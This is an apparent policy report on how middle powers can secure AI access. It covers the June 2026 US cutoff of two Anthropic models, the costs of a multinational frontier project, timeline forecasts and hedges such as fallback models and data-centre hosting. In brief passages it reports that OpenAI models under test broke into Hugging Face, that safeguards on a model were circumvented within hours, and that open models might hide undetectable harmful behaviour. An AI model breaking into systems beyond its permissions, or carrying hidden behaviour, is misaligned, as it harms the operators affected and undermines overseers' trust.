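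Much defensive work still doesn't need the best model. Woodward and Rogoyski's examples are sorting through security logs, deciding which flaws to fix first and reviewing code. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models undergoing a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. In October, however, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. The obvious remedy is to deliver updates faster, which a country can do without a frontier model.

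Outside security, an older model is good enough for many uses. Mozilla describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone, with no signal. It also finds that open and closed models can both do tasks that take less than eight hours. One programmer commenting on *How far behind are open models?* has access to a frontier model but sometimes prefers a small open one because it needs close supervision, which forces them to keep understanding the code.

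Older open models are also cheaper. On tasks that both could always solve, UK AISI paid about $6 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15 for a comparable closed model. Lower prices allow more attempts. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, slightly better than a single attempt by a model that succeeds 60 percent of the time. The extra attempts help when the user can identify a correct answer, as a programmer can by running tests, but not when a patient can't tell which of ten diagnoses is correct.

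### The June 2026 cutoff

A country that adopts AI has to rely on foreign suppliers and their governments for uses that require the best AI. In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could withdraw access to it.

Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, according to Asia Times. Fable 5, the more widely used of the two, had safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The same day, an official at Britain's AISI wrote that his team had found a way round some of these safeguards within hours. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had called senior officials about a similar discovery by his own researchers. The White House asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and Anthropic declined.

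On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreigner in the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic objected that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Axios' *Scoop* reports a different reason from an administration official, who said the models had to stay locked down until the US government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. An ally with equally weak systems would have had to wait for the same tools.

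Allied governments complained that the order treated them like adversaries. A European Commission spokesman said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The British MP Tom Tugendhat said dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. The French politicians Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau described the order as a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support companies such as Mistral. Woodward and Rogoyski report that President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

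The Commerce Department relaxed the order in stages. According to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026), the department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies on 26 June, but kept the limits on Fable 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

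The episode is strong evidence that the United States can cut off its allies within hours, but weak evidence about how much a cutoff would hurt. The two models had been out for only three days, so most customers could go back to whatever they had used the week before. But some businesses had built the new models into their work and had to stop in the middle of tasks. If the order had covered every Anthropic model, or every American one, the damage would have been far greater.

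Customers who bought the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to the models' developer. Buying one model from three resellers would not have protected a country. There was also no scheme in place to favour allies. The Biden administration had drawn up one that favoured eighteen close allies in January 2025, but the Trump administration cancelled it that May.

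Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski said the United States had never before enforced export controls on access to a running model. Until then, it had generally not treated a foreigner's use of software on an American server as an export. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. This can limit a middle power's access without a shutdown, because approval may come late or never.

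### Price rises, rationing and cutoff

Leicht describes access risks besides a total cutoff, which he compares to Russia's use of energy exports. Suppliers may raise their prices year after year, as software companies often do, or ration supply, as oil exporters do.

Open models limit how much suppliers can charge for frontier models. Suppose a frontier model saves a hospital group $10 million a year, and an open model saves it $8 million after running costs. The supplier can charge up to $2 million a year before the group does better with the open model. If open models fall further behind and save only $3 million, the supplier can charge up to $7 million. The frontier premium therefore affects even countries that never lose access, because it limits how much suppliers can charge them.

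Rationing may be more likely than a cutoff because no government has to order it. A company that runs AI for foreign customers could use the same chips to train its next model or serve customers at home. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing three to four times a year, while demand appears to be growing about ten times. At those rates, demand relative to supply would nearly triple in a year. Leicht notes that a contract offers limited protection because an exporter can always claim a shortage beyond its control. Higher prices would reduce demand somewhat, but they might do so by pricing out users such as poor hospitals.

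Leicht calls a cutoff a "nuclear option" because it would destroy the exporting country's credibility and ruin its AI companies' foreign business for a long time. The June 2026 order, which came after he wrote, showed that a government may use a milder version, aimed at two models for a few weeks, without expecting such severe consequences. Smaller cutoffs do less damage, which makes them easier for the exporting country to order and easier for the importing country to survive.

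### Restriction and capability

The reasons to restrict AI grow stronger as it becomes more powerful, so a country that adopts may lose access when access is most valuable. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the abilities that justify restrictions, such as finding unknown flaws in software, are the same ones that allied defenders need. If a model could disable a power grid, its home government will want to control it, and every other government will want to use it to protect its own grid. Models that can do nothing dangerous are easy to export, but they are probably also easy to replace.

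This makes average reliability a misleading guide. Suppose that in an ordinary year access to the best model is worth 1 unit more than the best substitute, and in a year of dramatic progress it is worth 10. Each kind of year is equally likely. The country has access 95 percent of the time in ordinary years and 50 percent in dramatic ones. A planner who multiplies the average value, 5.5, by the average reliability, 72.5 percent, gets about 4 units a year. The correct figure is

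½ × 0.95 × 1 + ½ × 0.50 × 10 ≈ 3 units.

The planner has overestimated the value of imported AI by a third, although both averages were right.

Three restrictions on AI models in 2026 were responses to better cyber abilities. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in April, the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open models, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. The three have different interests, so the link between capability and restriction is unlikely to be specific to one administration.

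A developer can weaken the link by selling a model widely with safeguards that block dangerous uses, and giving the unrestricted version only to customers it has checked. Fable 5 was an attempt at this. If safeguards work well enough to satisfy governments, foreign banks and factories could keep using the best models, and only security agencies would have to negotiate for the full version. The June order came about because officials did not trust the safeguards, and Anthropic doubts that any company can currently make them perfect. Economic access therefore depends partly on technical progress in safeguards, over which most middle powers have little influence.

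People who are less worried about access point out that AI companies want foreign revenue and that their investors expect it. Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing days before the June order, so it had a strong reason to keep its customers. But the government made the decision to cut them off, and Anthropic's commercial interests did not prevent it. Foreign revenue does give companies a motive to lobby against restrictions, and that lobbying probably helps to shorten them.

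The restrictions were also short. Nineteen days without the newest model matters very little in a ten-year takeoff, but it is about a fifth of a three-month one. Woodward and Rogoyski add that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. One episode is too little evidence to predict how often they would restrict access again, or for how long.

Suppliers lose money when they cut off a large customer, but the customer usually loses more, so heavy use may not protect a country. If suppliers keep 2.2 percent of the gains, the share that Nordhaus estimated for past innovators, the country loses about 44 times as much from a complete cutoff as the suppliers lose in fees. When chips are scarce, the suppliers can sell the freed capacity to someone else. The gap is wider if the country has bargained its fees down. Open models reduce the imbalance, since the country then loses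 only the difference between the best model and the next best.

However, the exporting government risks losing influence as well as fees. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States deliberately degraded its civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny the service after that. Europe responded by building its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. If allies think they cannot count on access to American AI, some will spend money on alternatives or turn to China, and the United States will lose influence over them. This is a good reason for it not to cut off allies casually, but it would carry less weight with a government that believed it was months away from a decisive advantage.

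### Losing both at once

Suppose a country has a one-in-ten chance each year of losing access to the best models, and the same chance of having no adequate substitute. If the two are independent, the chance of both happening in the same year is one in a hundred. But one event could easily cause both. After a serious AI-enabled attack, the United States might restrict its closed models while China told its companies to stop publishing open ones. The chance of both happening would then be much closer to one in ten than to one in a hundred.

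Washington has also considered acting against open models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies issued a joint statement defending open weights in July 2026, amid reports that the administration might restrict access to Chinese open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. A ban might not have applied to Japan or Canada. But many users run open models on American cloud services, and a country that did so could have found that both the AI it imported and the open models it would use as a substitute were subject to US jurisdiction.

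A country could still use weights it had already stored, but running them is harder than storing them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips working together for Kimi K3, and a whole economy would need many such groups. If closed models elsewhere kept advancing and no new open ones appeared, a country that was three months behind at the cutoff would be fifteen months behind a year later.

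## How timelines and takeoff speed change the case for building

A country that trains its own frontier models can't suddenly lose access to them, but developing that ability takes years. If transformative AI arrives first, the country pays for the project and gets little protection from it. Expecting transformative AI sooner can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for building. A government that shortens its forecast from twenty years to eight has more reason to build, because the danger is closer and there is still time to prepare. If it then shortens the forecast to two years, it has less reason to build, because the project would probably finish too late.

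### What a frontier project would take

In June, days after the United States cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimated the cost of such a project. Under the plan, a coalition of democracies would spend about $500 billion over four years to fund one company organised like an American AI developer.

| Item | Cost, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
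| Subsidies and payments to limit opposition at home | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented computing power until the data centres open | 25 |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht thinks the project would need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts with their data centres. That is roughly what one major American developer has scheduled. The project would serve fewer customers than that developer but might do more research. Leicht admits his numbers "might be off by a lot" and trusts only their order of magnitude. If the project needed twice as many chips, the total would be roughly $800 billion.

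The coalition could afford it, since $125 billion a year is about half a percent of the combined GDP of the European Union, Canada and Australia, which Leicht thinks are the most likely founders. Getting the chips would be harder, because Nvidia is an American company and a US government that restricted Fable 5 is unlikely to want allies to build their own version. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold things that American chip companies need, such as ASML's machines. South Korea's memory chips would make the threat stronger, but he doubts that South Korea, Japan or Britain would join, partly because they want American security guarantees.

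In his interview with Reed for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that a big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. Until then the project would have to rent computing clusters. Anthropic pays its rival xAI $1.25 billion a month for one cluster. At that price the project's $25 billion rental budget would last 20 months, which leaves little slack. Leicht expects a first model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of the first clusters starting up. If things go well, a frontier model might follow about two years after the launch.

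He also expects the price to rise quickly. He told Reed that a launch six months later would cost at least $600 billion, and that by the time governments had agreed to that, the project would need about $1 trillion. Chips would be scarcer, the leading developers would be further ahead, and the US government would be more alert. These are guesses, but an increase of 20 percent every six months would double the price in just under two years.

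*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, the Oxford proposal for a joint project, forecasts that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster of chips $20.6 billion, less than a tenth of Leicht's computing budget. Much of the difference arises because the *Blueprint* prices one training run and one cluster, while Leicht includes years of experiments, the AI agents that help with research, and the later stages of training. A government would have to pay for all of these, so his total is probably the better guide. The *Blueprint* also notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026, several times its own forecast of $1.1 billion.

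The *Blueprint*'s comparison of computing power shows how much the coalition would have to add. In October 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s, China had 231,000, and the other G7 members had 79,000 combined. These figures come from a database of known clusters and probably miss many. Even so, Leicht's 3 million chips are 38 times the total for the other G7 members, and his Blackwell chips are a generation newer and faster than H100s. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Together they would supply about a sixth of what Leicht thinks necessary, and only if no one else used them.

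The *Blueprint* is also optimistic about recruiting researchers. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this includes Canadians and Germans who have worked in California for years, and Leicht's $65 billion is his guess at the cost of hiring such people away. He thinks the project would especially need former employees of the frontier companies, because they bring unpublished methods with them. As those companies divide their research into separate teams, each person who leaves knows less.

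### Time needed and time left

Suppose several governments decide today to build, take six months to agree on funding, and need another four years to reach the frontier. Whether they finish in time depends on when AI matches human abilities and how long takeoff lasts after that.

| AI matches people in | Takeoff lasts | The project reaches the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 months | 2¼ years after AI far surpasses people |
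| 2 years | 10 years | 7½ years before |
| 7 years | 3 months | 2¾ years before |
| 7 years | 10 years | 12½ years before |
| 25 years | 3 months | 20¾ years before |

With a two-year timeline and a fast takeoff, the project fails even on Leicht's optimistic schedule, because it would finish three months too late even if it took two years rather than four. With a slow takeoff, the project would still work. The governments would have years to hire staff, copy published methods and install chips while AI improved gradually, and a six-month lag would do them little harm.

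If AI matches people in seven years and takeoff is fast, building might be worthwhile, but the coalition couldn't stop once it had a frontier model. Leicht expects such a model to help "for about three months" before competitors overtake it. As the example of the allies' joint project showed, a developer six months behind may get almost nothing from its work if takeoff lasts only three months. The coalition would therefore have to keep up with the leading developers for another two and three quarter years. At $125 billion a year, this would cost about $340 billion, minus whatever the company earned from sales.

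If AI is 25 years away, the same arithmetic favours waiting. Staying at the frontier for almost 21 years would cost about $2.6 trillion, even if the yearly cost never rose. A government could instead start in fifteen years and still have ten years left before AI arrives. At 5 percent interest, it would have to set aside only about $240 billion today to have $500 billion to spend when it starts.

The rising price Leicht describes makes every delay more expensive, but someone who expects transformative AI in 25 years should not expect it to keep rising at today's pace. If it rose by 20 percent every six months for fifteen years, it would reach about $119 trillion, roughly what the whole world now produces in a year. Long before then, either AI would have transformed the economy or spending at the frontier would have slowed. The danger in waiting is that transformative AI arrives sooner than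 forecast.

These schedules also depend on the project working as fast as the companies it is chasing. Leicht expects AI agents to do most of the work at a frontier developer by 2027. The best agents belong to American companies, which might refuse to sell them to a competitor. If agents double the leaders' pace and the project has nothing similar, it falls behind by another year's worth of progress each year.

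### Current forecasts

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. A 50 percent horizon of ten hours means the AI succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert ten hours, however long the AI takes.

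In March 2025 the best AI time horizon was about one hour. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months in METR's original results. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. If horizons keep doubling every four months, they will reach a working year of about 2,000 hours in late 2028. By then, a coalition launched today might have only just opened its first big data centre.

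The doubling time of METR's time horizons seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but if they double every four months, that is only about five months of progress. It would be more serious if METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, because then the trend itself could be wrong. The public data can't settle whether it did.

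*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so models passed through that range easily. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was a much bigger step than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of METR's trend look less impressive, but it is no reason to expect a slowdown now, because above 30 minutes longer tasks do get steadily harder for AI.

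These numbers mostly come from software tasks whose answers a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor said these results did not surprise him.

The technology writer Ramez Naam raises a different objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If task lengths in real work also doubled every four months, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of five doublings, or about 20 months. That would move a 2027 forecast to 2028 or 2029, which is still very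 soon. But Naam also finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the forecasts could be wrong by many years.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters have moved in the opposite direction. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their later forecasts concern a harder milestone, when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that Kokotajlo gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought it likely to happen in 2027, and saw a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI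 would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

METR investigators working inside Anthropic estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders can't check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

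Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks the AI Futures Project has gone somewhat too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027 at a little under half. Unless someone slows AI down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than this or if it collapses when AI takes longer.

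People who expected fast AI progress have recently been more accurate than those who expected slow progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated AI most, and experts underestimated it too. Mostly only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and what they promised in six months generally took six to eighteen months. This is useful evidence against dismissing short timelines, but it covers only one unusually fast period.

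Some of these disagreements are smaller than they look because people are forecasting different things. Lifland and colleagues predict when AI will be able to do certain work. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect the large effects to take decades, are mainly predicting when firms and governments will have changed how they operate. AI could take over research in 2028 and still not transform most of the economy until 2050. A government that fears a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage should plan around the earlier date, while one that mainly wants a share of the profits from selling AI has more time.

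If Lifland and colleagues are right, a project launched today to prevent foreign dominance would probably come too late, unless takeoff is slow or the leading developers agree to a long pause that leaves followers free to continue. The *Blueprint*, published in November 2025, noted that many experts expected superhuman general AI within five to ten years, the range in which a four-year project makes most sense. A supporter of the *Blueprint* who now expects superhuman general AI in 2027 should be less keen on building than before, even though the danger has grown.

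Forecasts also change faster than a government can finish a project. Kokotajlo's forecast shifted by about a year in three months, while a frontier project needs at least two years even on Leicht's optimistic schedule. A government that started or cancelled its project with each new forecast would never finish it.

### The disagreement over building

Leicht and the *Blueprint* agree that a national champion, a domestic company that its government backs against foreign rivals, won't reach the frontier alone. The *Blueprint* objects that several national efforts would duplicate one another's data centres. Leicht thinks top researchers believe companies such as Mistral and Cohere have already failed, and would not join a project built around them. He proposes that the coalition buy these companies and take on their staff, but not keep their structures.

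The *Blueprint* and Leicht disagree about whether a joint project that falls short would still be worth having. The *Blueprint* says the investment is "not all-or-nothing", because even a project that missed the frontier would bring researchers home and leave behind data and infrastructure. Leicht replies that having the second-best models would not protect countries if the United States withheld its best models and those proved decisive, and that importing American models would be cheaper if the United States kept selling them.

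The *Blueprint* also argues that starting now keeps options open, because members will have lost little by coordinating if AI stops improving. This is a good argument for sharing data, planning data centres together and agreeing on rules for a joint company. It doesn't support the whole of Leicht's project, because members would have to commit their money on the first day and couldn't withdraw it if AI stopped improving. Leicht wants this commitment because the United States would otherwise try to lure members away one at a time.

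The *Blueprint* suggests looking for new methods that need less computing power, citing DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. Leicht accepts that such methods may exist but thinks an American company with more chips would probably find them first.

Guy Ward-Jackson, who called national frontier models a distraction, accepts much of Leicht's reasoning but worries that it will persuade governments to do nothing. In *The Future's Not Set*, he proposes that middle powers first form a coalition to bargain jointly for access, using the parts of the supply chain they control. If that works, they save $500 billion. If it fails because the United States picks off members, the larger project would have failed for the same reason, and they will have learned this at little expense. If it works only for a while, the coalition already exists and can start building.

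His plan takes time. On Leicht's figures, a coalition that bargained for six months and then had to build would pay $600 billion instead of $500 billion. If the coalition would otherwise be certain to build, bargaining first saves money on average when its chance of success is above one in six. If bargaining takes a year and the price reaches $720 billion, the chance has to exceed about 31 percent. These thresholds seem fairly low, but they leave out the risk of finishing too late, which is small if transformative AI is ten years away and may be decisive if it is four years away.

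Building and bargaining also depend on the same leverage. Leicht would use the coalition's control of ASML's machines to secure its supply of Nvidia chips, while Ward-Jackson would use it to obtain frontier models. A coalition that had threatened to withhold the machines and then backed down would find it harder to make the threat again.

*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, defends national models by arguing that countries can create a comparative advantage through investment rather than accept the ones they have. Its example is South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steelmaking. The country had no iron ore and little domestic demand, and the world's most efficient producer, Nippon Steel, was in nearby Japan. On that advice the US Export-Import Bank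 refused a loan to the new Pohang Iron and Steel Company, POSCO. By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the world's most efficient steelmaker, and by 1985 its production costs were below Nippon Steel's.

POSCO shows that expert advice against a new industry can be badly wrong. It is weaker evidence about the odds of success, because one success doesn't reveal how many similar projects failed. South Korea also had twelve years to catch up in an industry where the best producers' methods changed slowly, whereas the *Blueprint* projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise by a factor of 2.4 every year. A steelmaker can also win customers by selling ordinary steel at a lower price, but Leicht sees no real market for a model that is slightly worse than the best one and costs nearly as much. The comparison would fit AI better if progress at the frontier slowed, because there would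 then be time to build.

### Frontier parity and fallback models

*Against Comparative Advantage* recommends that middle powers keep buying American frontier models and build weaker ones of their own as an "always-on fallback" for times when access is severely limited. Unlike POSCO, which had to beat the best producer in the world, these national models wouldn't need to beat their American competitors. Each country would have a state-backed laboratory, supported by domestic companies that don't want to depend on American suppliers, and the laboratories might later merge.

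A fallback is much cheaper than matching the frontier. The *Blueprint* projects that a leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028. Woodward and Rogoyski use an estimate that better methods cut the cost of reaching any given level of ability by a factor of about 2.8 each year. In 2028, a country could therefore train a model that matches the leading one of 2027 for about $1 billion, or that of 2026 for about $140 million. Salaries, failed experiments and the computers to run the model would add a good deal to the cost, but they would add much more at the frontier.

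Leicht's objection to follower models is weaker when they are meant as a fallback. He considers a world with closed access and one with open access, but a country can also move between the two. Access to Fable 5 disappeared for 19 days and then came back. During a gap like that, a hospital needs software that can still sort its referrals, and a model from last year can do that even if it can't compete with newer ones. Leicht himself says that countries should encourage such models if ordinary economic policy is enough to produce them.

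A country may not need to build its own fallback if it can store an open-weight model. Suppose AI supports 5 percent of output in a $2 trillion economy, about the size of South Korea's, and so is worth $100 billion a year. A three-month cutoff with no substitute would cost $25 billion. A domestic model that could do 80 percent of the work would save $20 billion of this, so if the chance of such a cutoff is one in ten each year, the model is worth up to $2 billion a year. But if a stored open model could do 70 percent of the work, the domestic one would save only another $2.5 billion, and would be worth $250 million a year. That would not pay for a $1 billion training run every year, though several allies could share the cost of one.

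The case for building a fallback therefore depends mainly on distrust of open models. *Against Comparative Advantage* gives two reasons for that distrust. Chinese developers, who make the best open models, might hide harmful behaviour in them that no test can reliably find, and developers anywhere may stop publishing their models as the models become more dangerous or expensive. A country with its own team could also keep improving its model during a long cutoff, while a stored open model would become outdated. These reasons are strong for defence and intelligence services but weaker for a tax office that wants to summarise letters.

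The essay is less convincing when it recommends fallback models for fields "where marginal differences in capability matter", because a model below the frontier helps least in those fields. A national model might be safer than a Chinese one for defending a power grid, but it would still be weaker than an attacker's frontier model.

Timelines matter much less for a fallback than for frontier parity. A coalition should try to reach the frontier only if it believes that second-best models will leave it at others' mercy, that it can't rely on American access, that it can get the chips, and that it has at least four or five years or can expect a slow takeoff. A fallback makes sense if cutoffs are likely enough and essential services would suffer without AI. Both conditions could hold whether transformative AI is three years away or thirty. A fast takeoff would make a fallback nearly useless against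 a hostile frontier builder, but the fallback could still do the work it did before, such as scheduling operations.

How large a fallback a country needs depends on how much it has adopted AI. A government whose ministries barely use AI can go back to its old procedures if access is interrupted for a few weeks. Once hospitals and tax offices have reorganised around AI and the people who knew the old procedures have left, the same interruption does far more damage, so a fallback that was once poor value becomes worth paying for.

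## Hedges that a country can add to an adoption strategy

A fallback model keeps essential services running when access to foreign AI fails. It does not replace lost tax revenue or restrain a foreign government that no longer needs its allies. Other hedges address those problems, ranging from better contracts to a plan for a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries.

Chatham House describes four pathways for a middle power. The country can specialise in something others need, as the Netherlands has with chip-making machines, or align itself with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has with the United States. It can share costs and bargaining power with its neighbours, as EU members do. Or it can combine foreign suppliers with a few national capabilities, as Japan does. Chatham House calls this last pathway hedging. It describes alignment as a bet that one superpower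 will stay willing and able to provide access, and says that alignment "is not a hedge".

### Contracts and several suppliers

A government can start with its contracts. Chatham House recommends agreements between governments that guarantee access and set out when the supplier's side may suspend it. Ministries should also insist on systems that work with more than one company's models, set aside money for an emergency switch to another supplier, and negotiate with that supplier in advance. A country could do most of this as existing contracts expire. The main drawback is that running several systems takes more skilled staff than running one. Mixing American, Chinese and European suppliers may also make all three suspicious.

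Adding a second American supplier reduces a country's risk of losing access to AI more than adding a third does. Suppose each American developer has an independent 5 percent chance of a serious interruption each year, and there is a 5 percent chance each year that the US government restricts all of them. With one supplier, a country has almost a 10 percent chance of losing access in a given year. A second supplier cuts the chance of losing all access to just over 5 percent. A third makes almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from US government restrictions.

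A contract with a company does not bind the company's government. The June order cut off governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks after Anthropic announced that they would have access to Mythos (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Contracts and spare suppliers therefore protect a country well against price rises and company failures, which matter in any AI future, but poorly against a government that thinks AI will decide who dominates.

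### Buying together

Governments could also use their purchases to create suppliers outside the United States and China. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit a fixed share of their spending in fields such as telecommunications, defence and robotics, and let one another's companies compete for it. A company with guaranteed orders can borrow against them, as Airbus did with its first aircraft.

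EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. One percent of that is €20 billion, twice the public money offered for the EU's AI gigafactories. The money is already budgeted, so the EU would not need its members' unanimous consent to raise it. World Trade Organization rules limit discrimination against foreign suppliers, but they include security exceptions that Brookings wants governments to use aggressively.

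Brookings would have the group concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports. China is already strong in robotics and would win on price, but a regulator might refuse a Chinese controller in a power station however cheap it was. The group could still adapt open American or Chinese models for use inside these systems where that is safe.

Even this narrower plan would probably need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most likely European and national sources would provide only tens of billions. It would also be slow, since the first gigafactories will probably not open until mid-2028. Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 corporate and institutional investors, aims to have a model for robots around fiscal year 2030. It will still depend on the United States, because its computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Because joint buying is slow,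 it suits a future in which AI spreads gradually through industry. It could easily fail for lack of anyone in charge, as Europe's cloud project Gaia-X did. Gaia-X spent years on standards and produced no serious competitor to the American companies.

### Hosting data centres

A country can offer AI companies land, permits and electricity in return for guaranteed access to their models. Forethought thinks this would suit the companies too, because data centres abroad would give them more bargaining power with their own government.

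*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that companies mainly want to start AI data centres quickly. It models a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over twelve years, then changes one condition at a time. An American site of this size is worth roughly $10 billion over its life.

| Change at the American site | Value lost, $ million |
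|---|---|
| Opening a year late | 550 |
| Electricity at twice the price | 441 |
| No state tax incentives | 338 |
| Opening three months late | 178 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |

Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the investment and cost much the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour makes little difference. A working site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month. Most of the revenue missed during a delay arrives later, so a year's delay costs much less than a year's revenue, but more than a doubling of the electricity price would.

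A large data centre takes about 22 months to go from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude early planning, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues caution that projects vary widely and that their model rests on many contestable assumptions. The figures still help a government judge what it can offer companies. Cutting a year from its approval process would be worth about half a billion dollars to the company building the site, at little cost to taxpayers. India's twenty-year tax holiday could be worth as much to a company with a site of this size, but the government loses the tax revenue.

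Some of the delay is fairly easy to remove. People in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two thirds of requests for grid connections "vanish" when developers have to pay for them. The International Energy Agency estimates that if data centres reduced their demand on the grid 1 percent of the time, the United States and the EU could connect about 110 gigawatts more data centre capacity.

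A country that hosts a data centre can tax it, inspect it and require its owner to work with local companies. The tax could matter a good deal if wages shrink as a source of revenue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also compare hosts with oil exporters, because a country or bloc with even a few percent of the world's AI computing power could threaten real damage by switching it off, if others believed the threat.

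A country that hosts servers doesn't control the models running on them, and any local copy falls behind without updates from its developer. The June order applied to anyone abroad, wherever the servers were. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compare the positions of 47 countries and territories and warn that the location of a company's headquarters or factory doesn't establish government control.

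Data centres are also vulnerable to attack. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, data centres are likely to attract more attention from adversaries as they multiply. Hosting works best if, for about a decade, demand for AI is high and the United States still needs other countries' electricity. In a fast takeoff, a country that starts building after the warning signs appear will probably not finish in time.

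### Control of scarce supplies

A country that makes something AI developers can't do without has more bargaining power than one that only hosts their data centres. Winter-Levy and his co-authors consider such a position valuable in almost every future, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. Institut Jacques Delors' *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) argues that Europe already holds several such chokepoints and could use them to deter both the United States and China, while offering other countries co-operation on new markets and decarbonisation.

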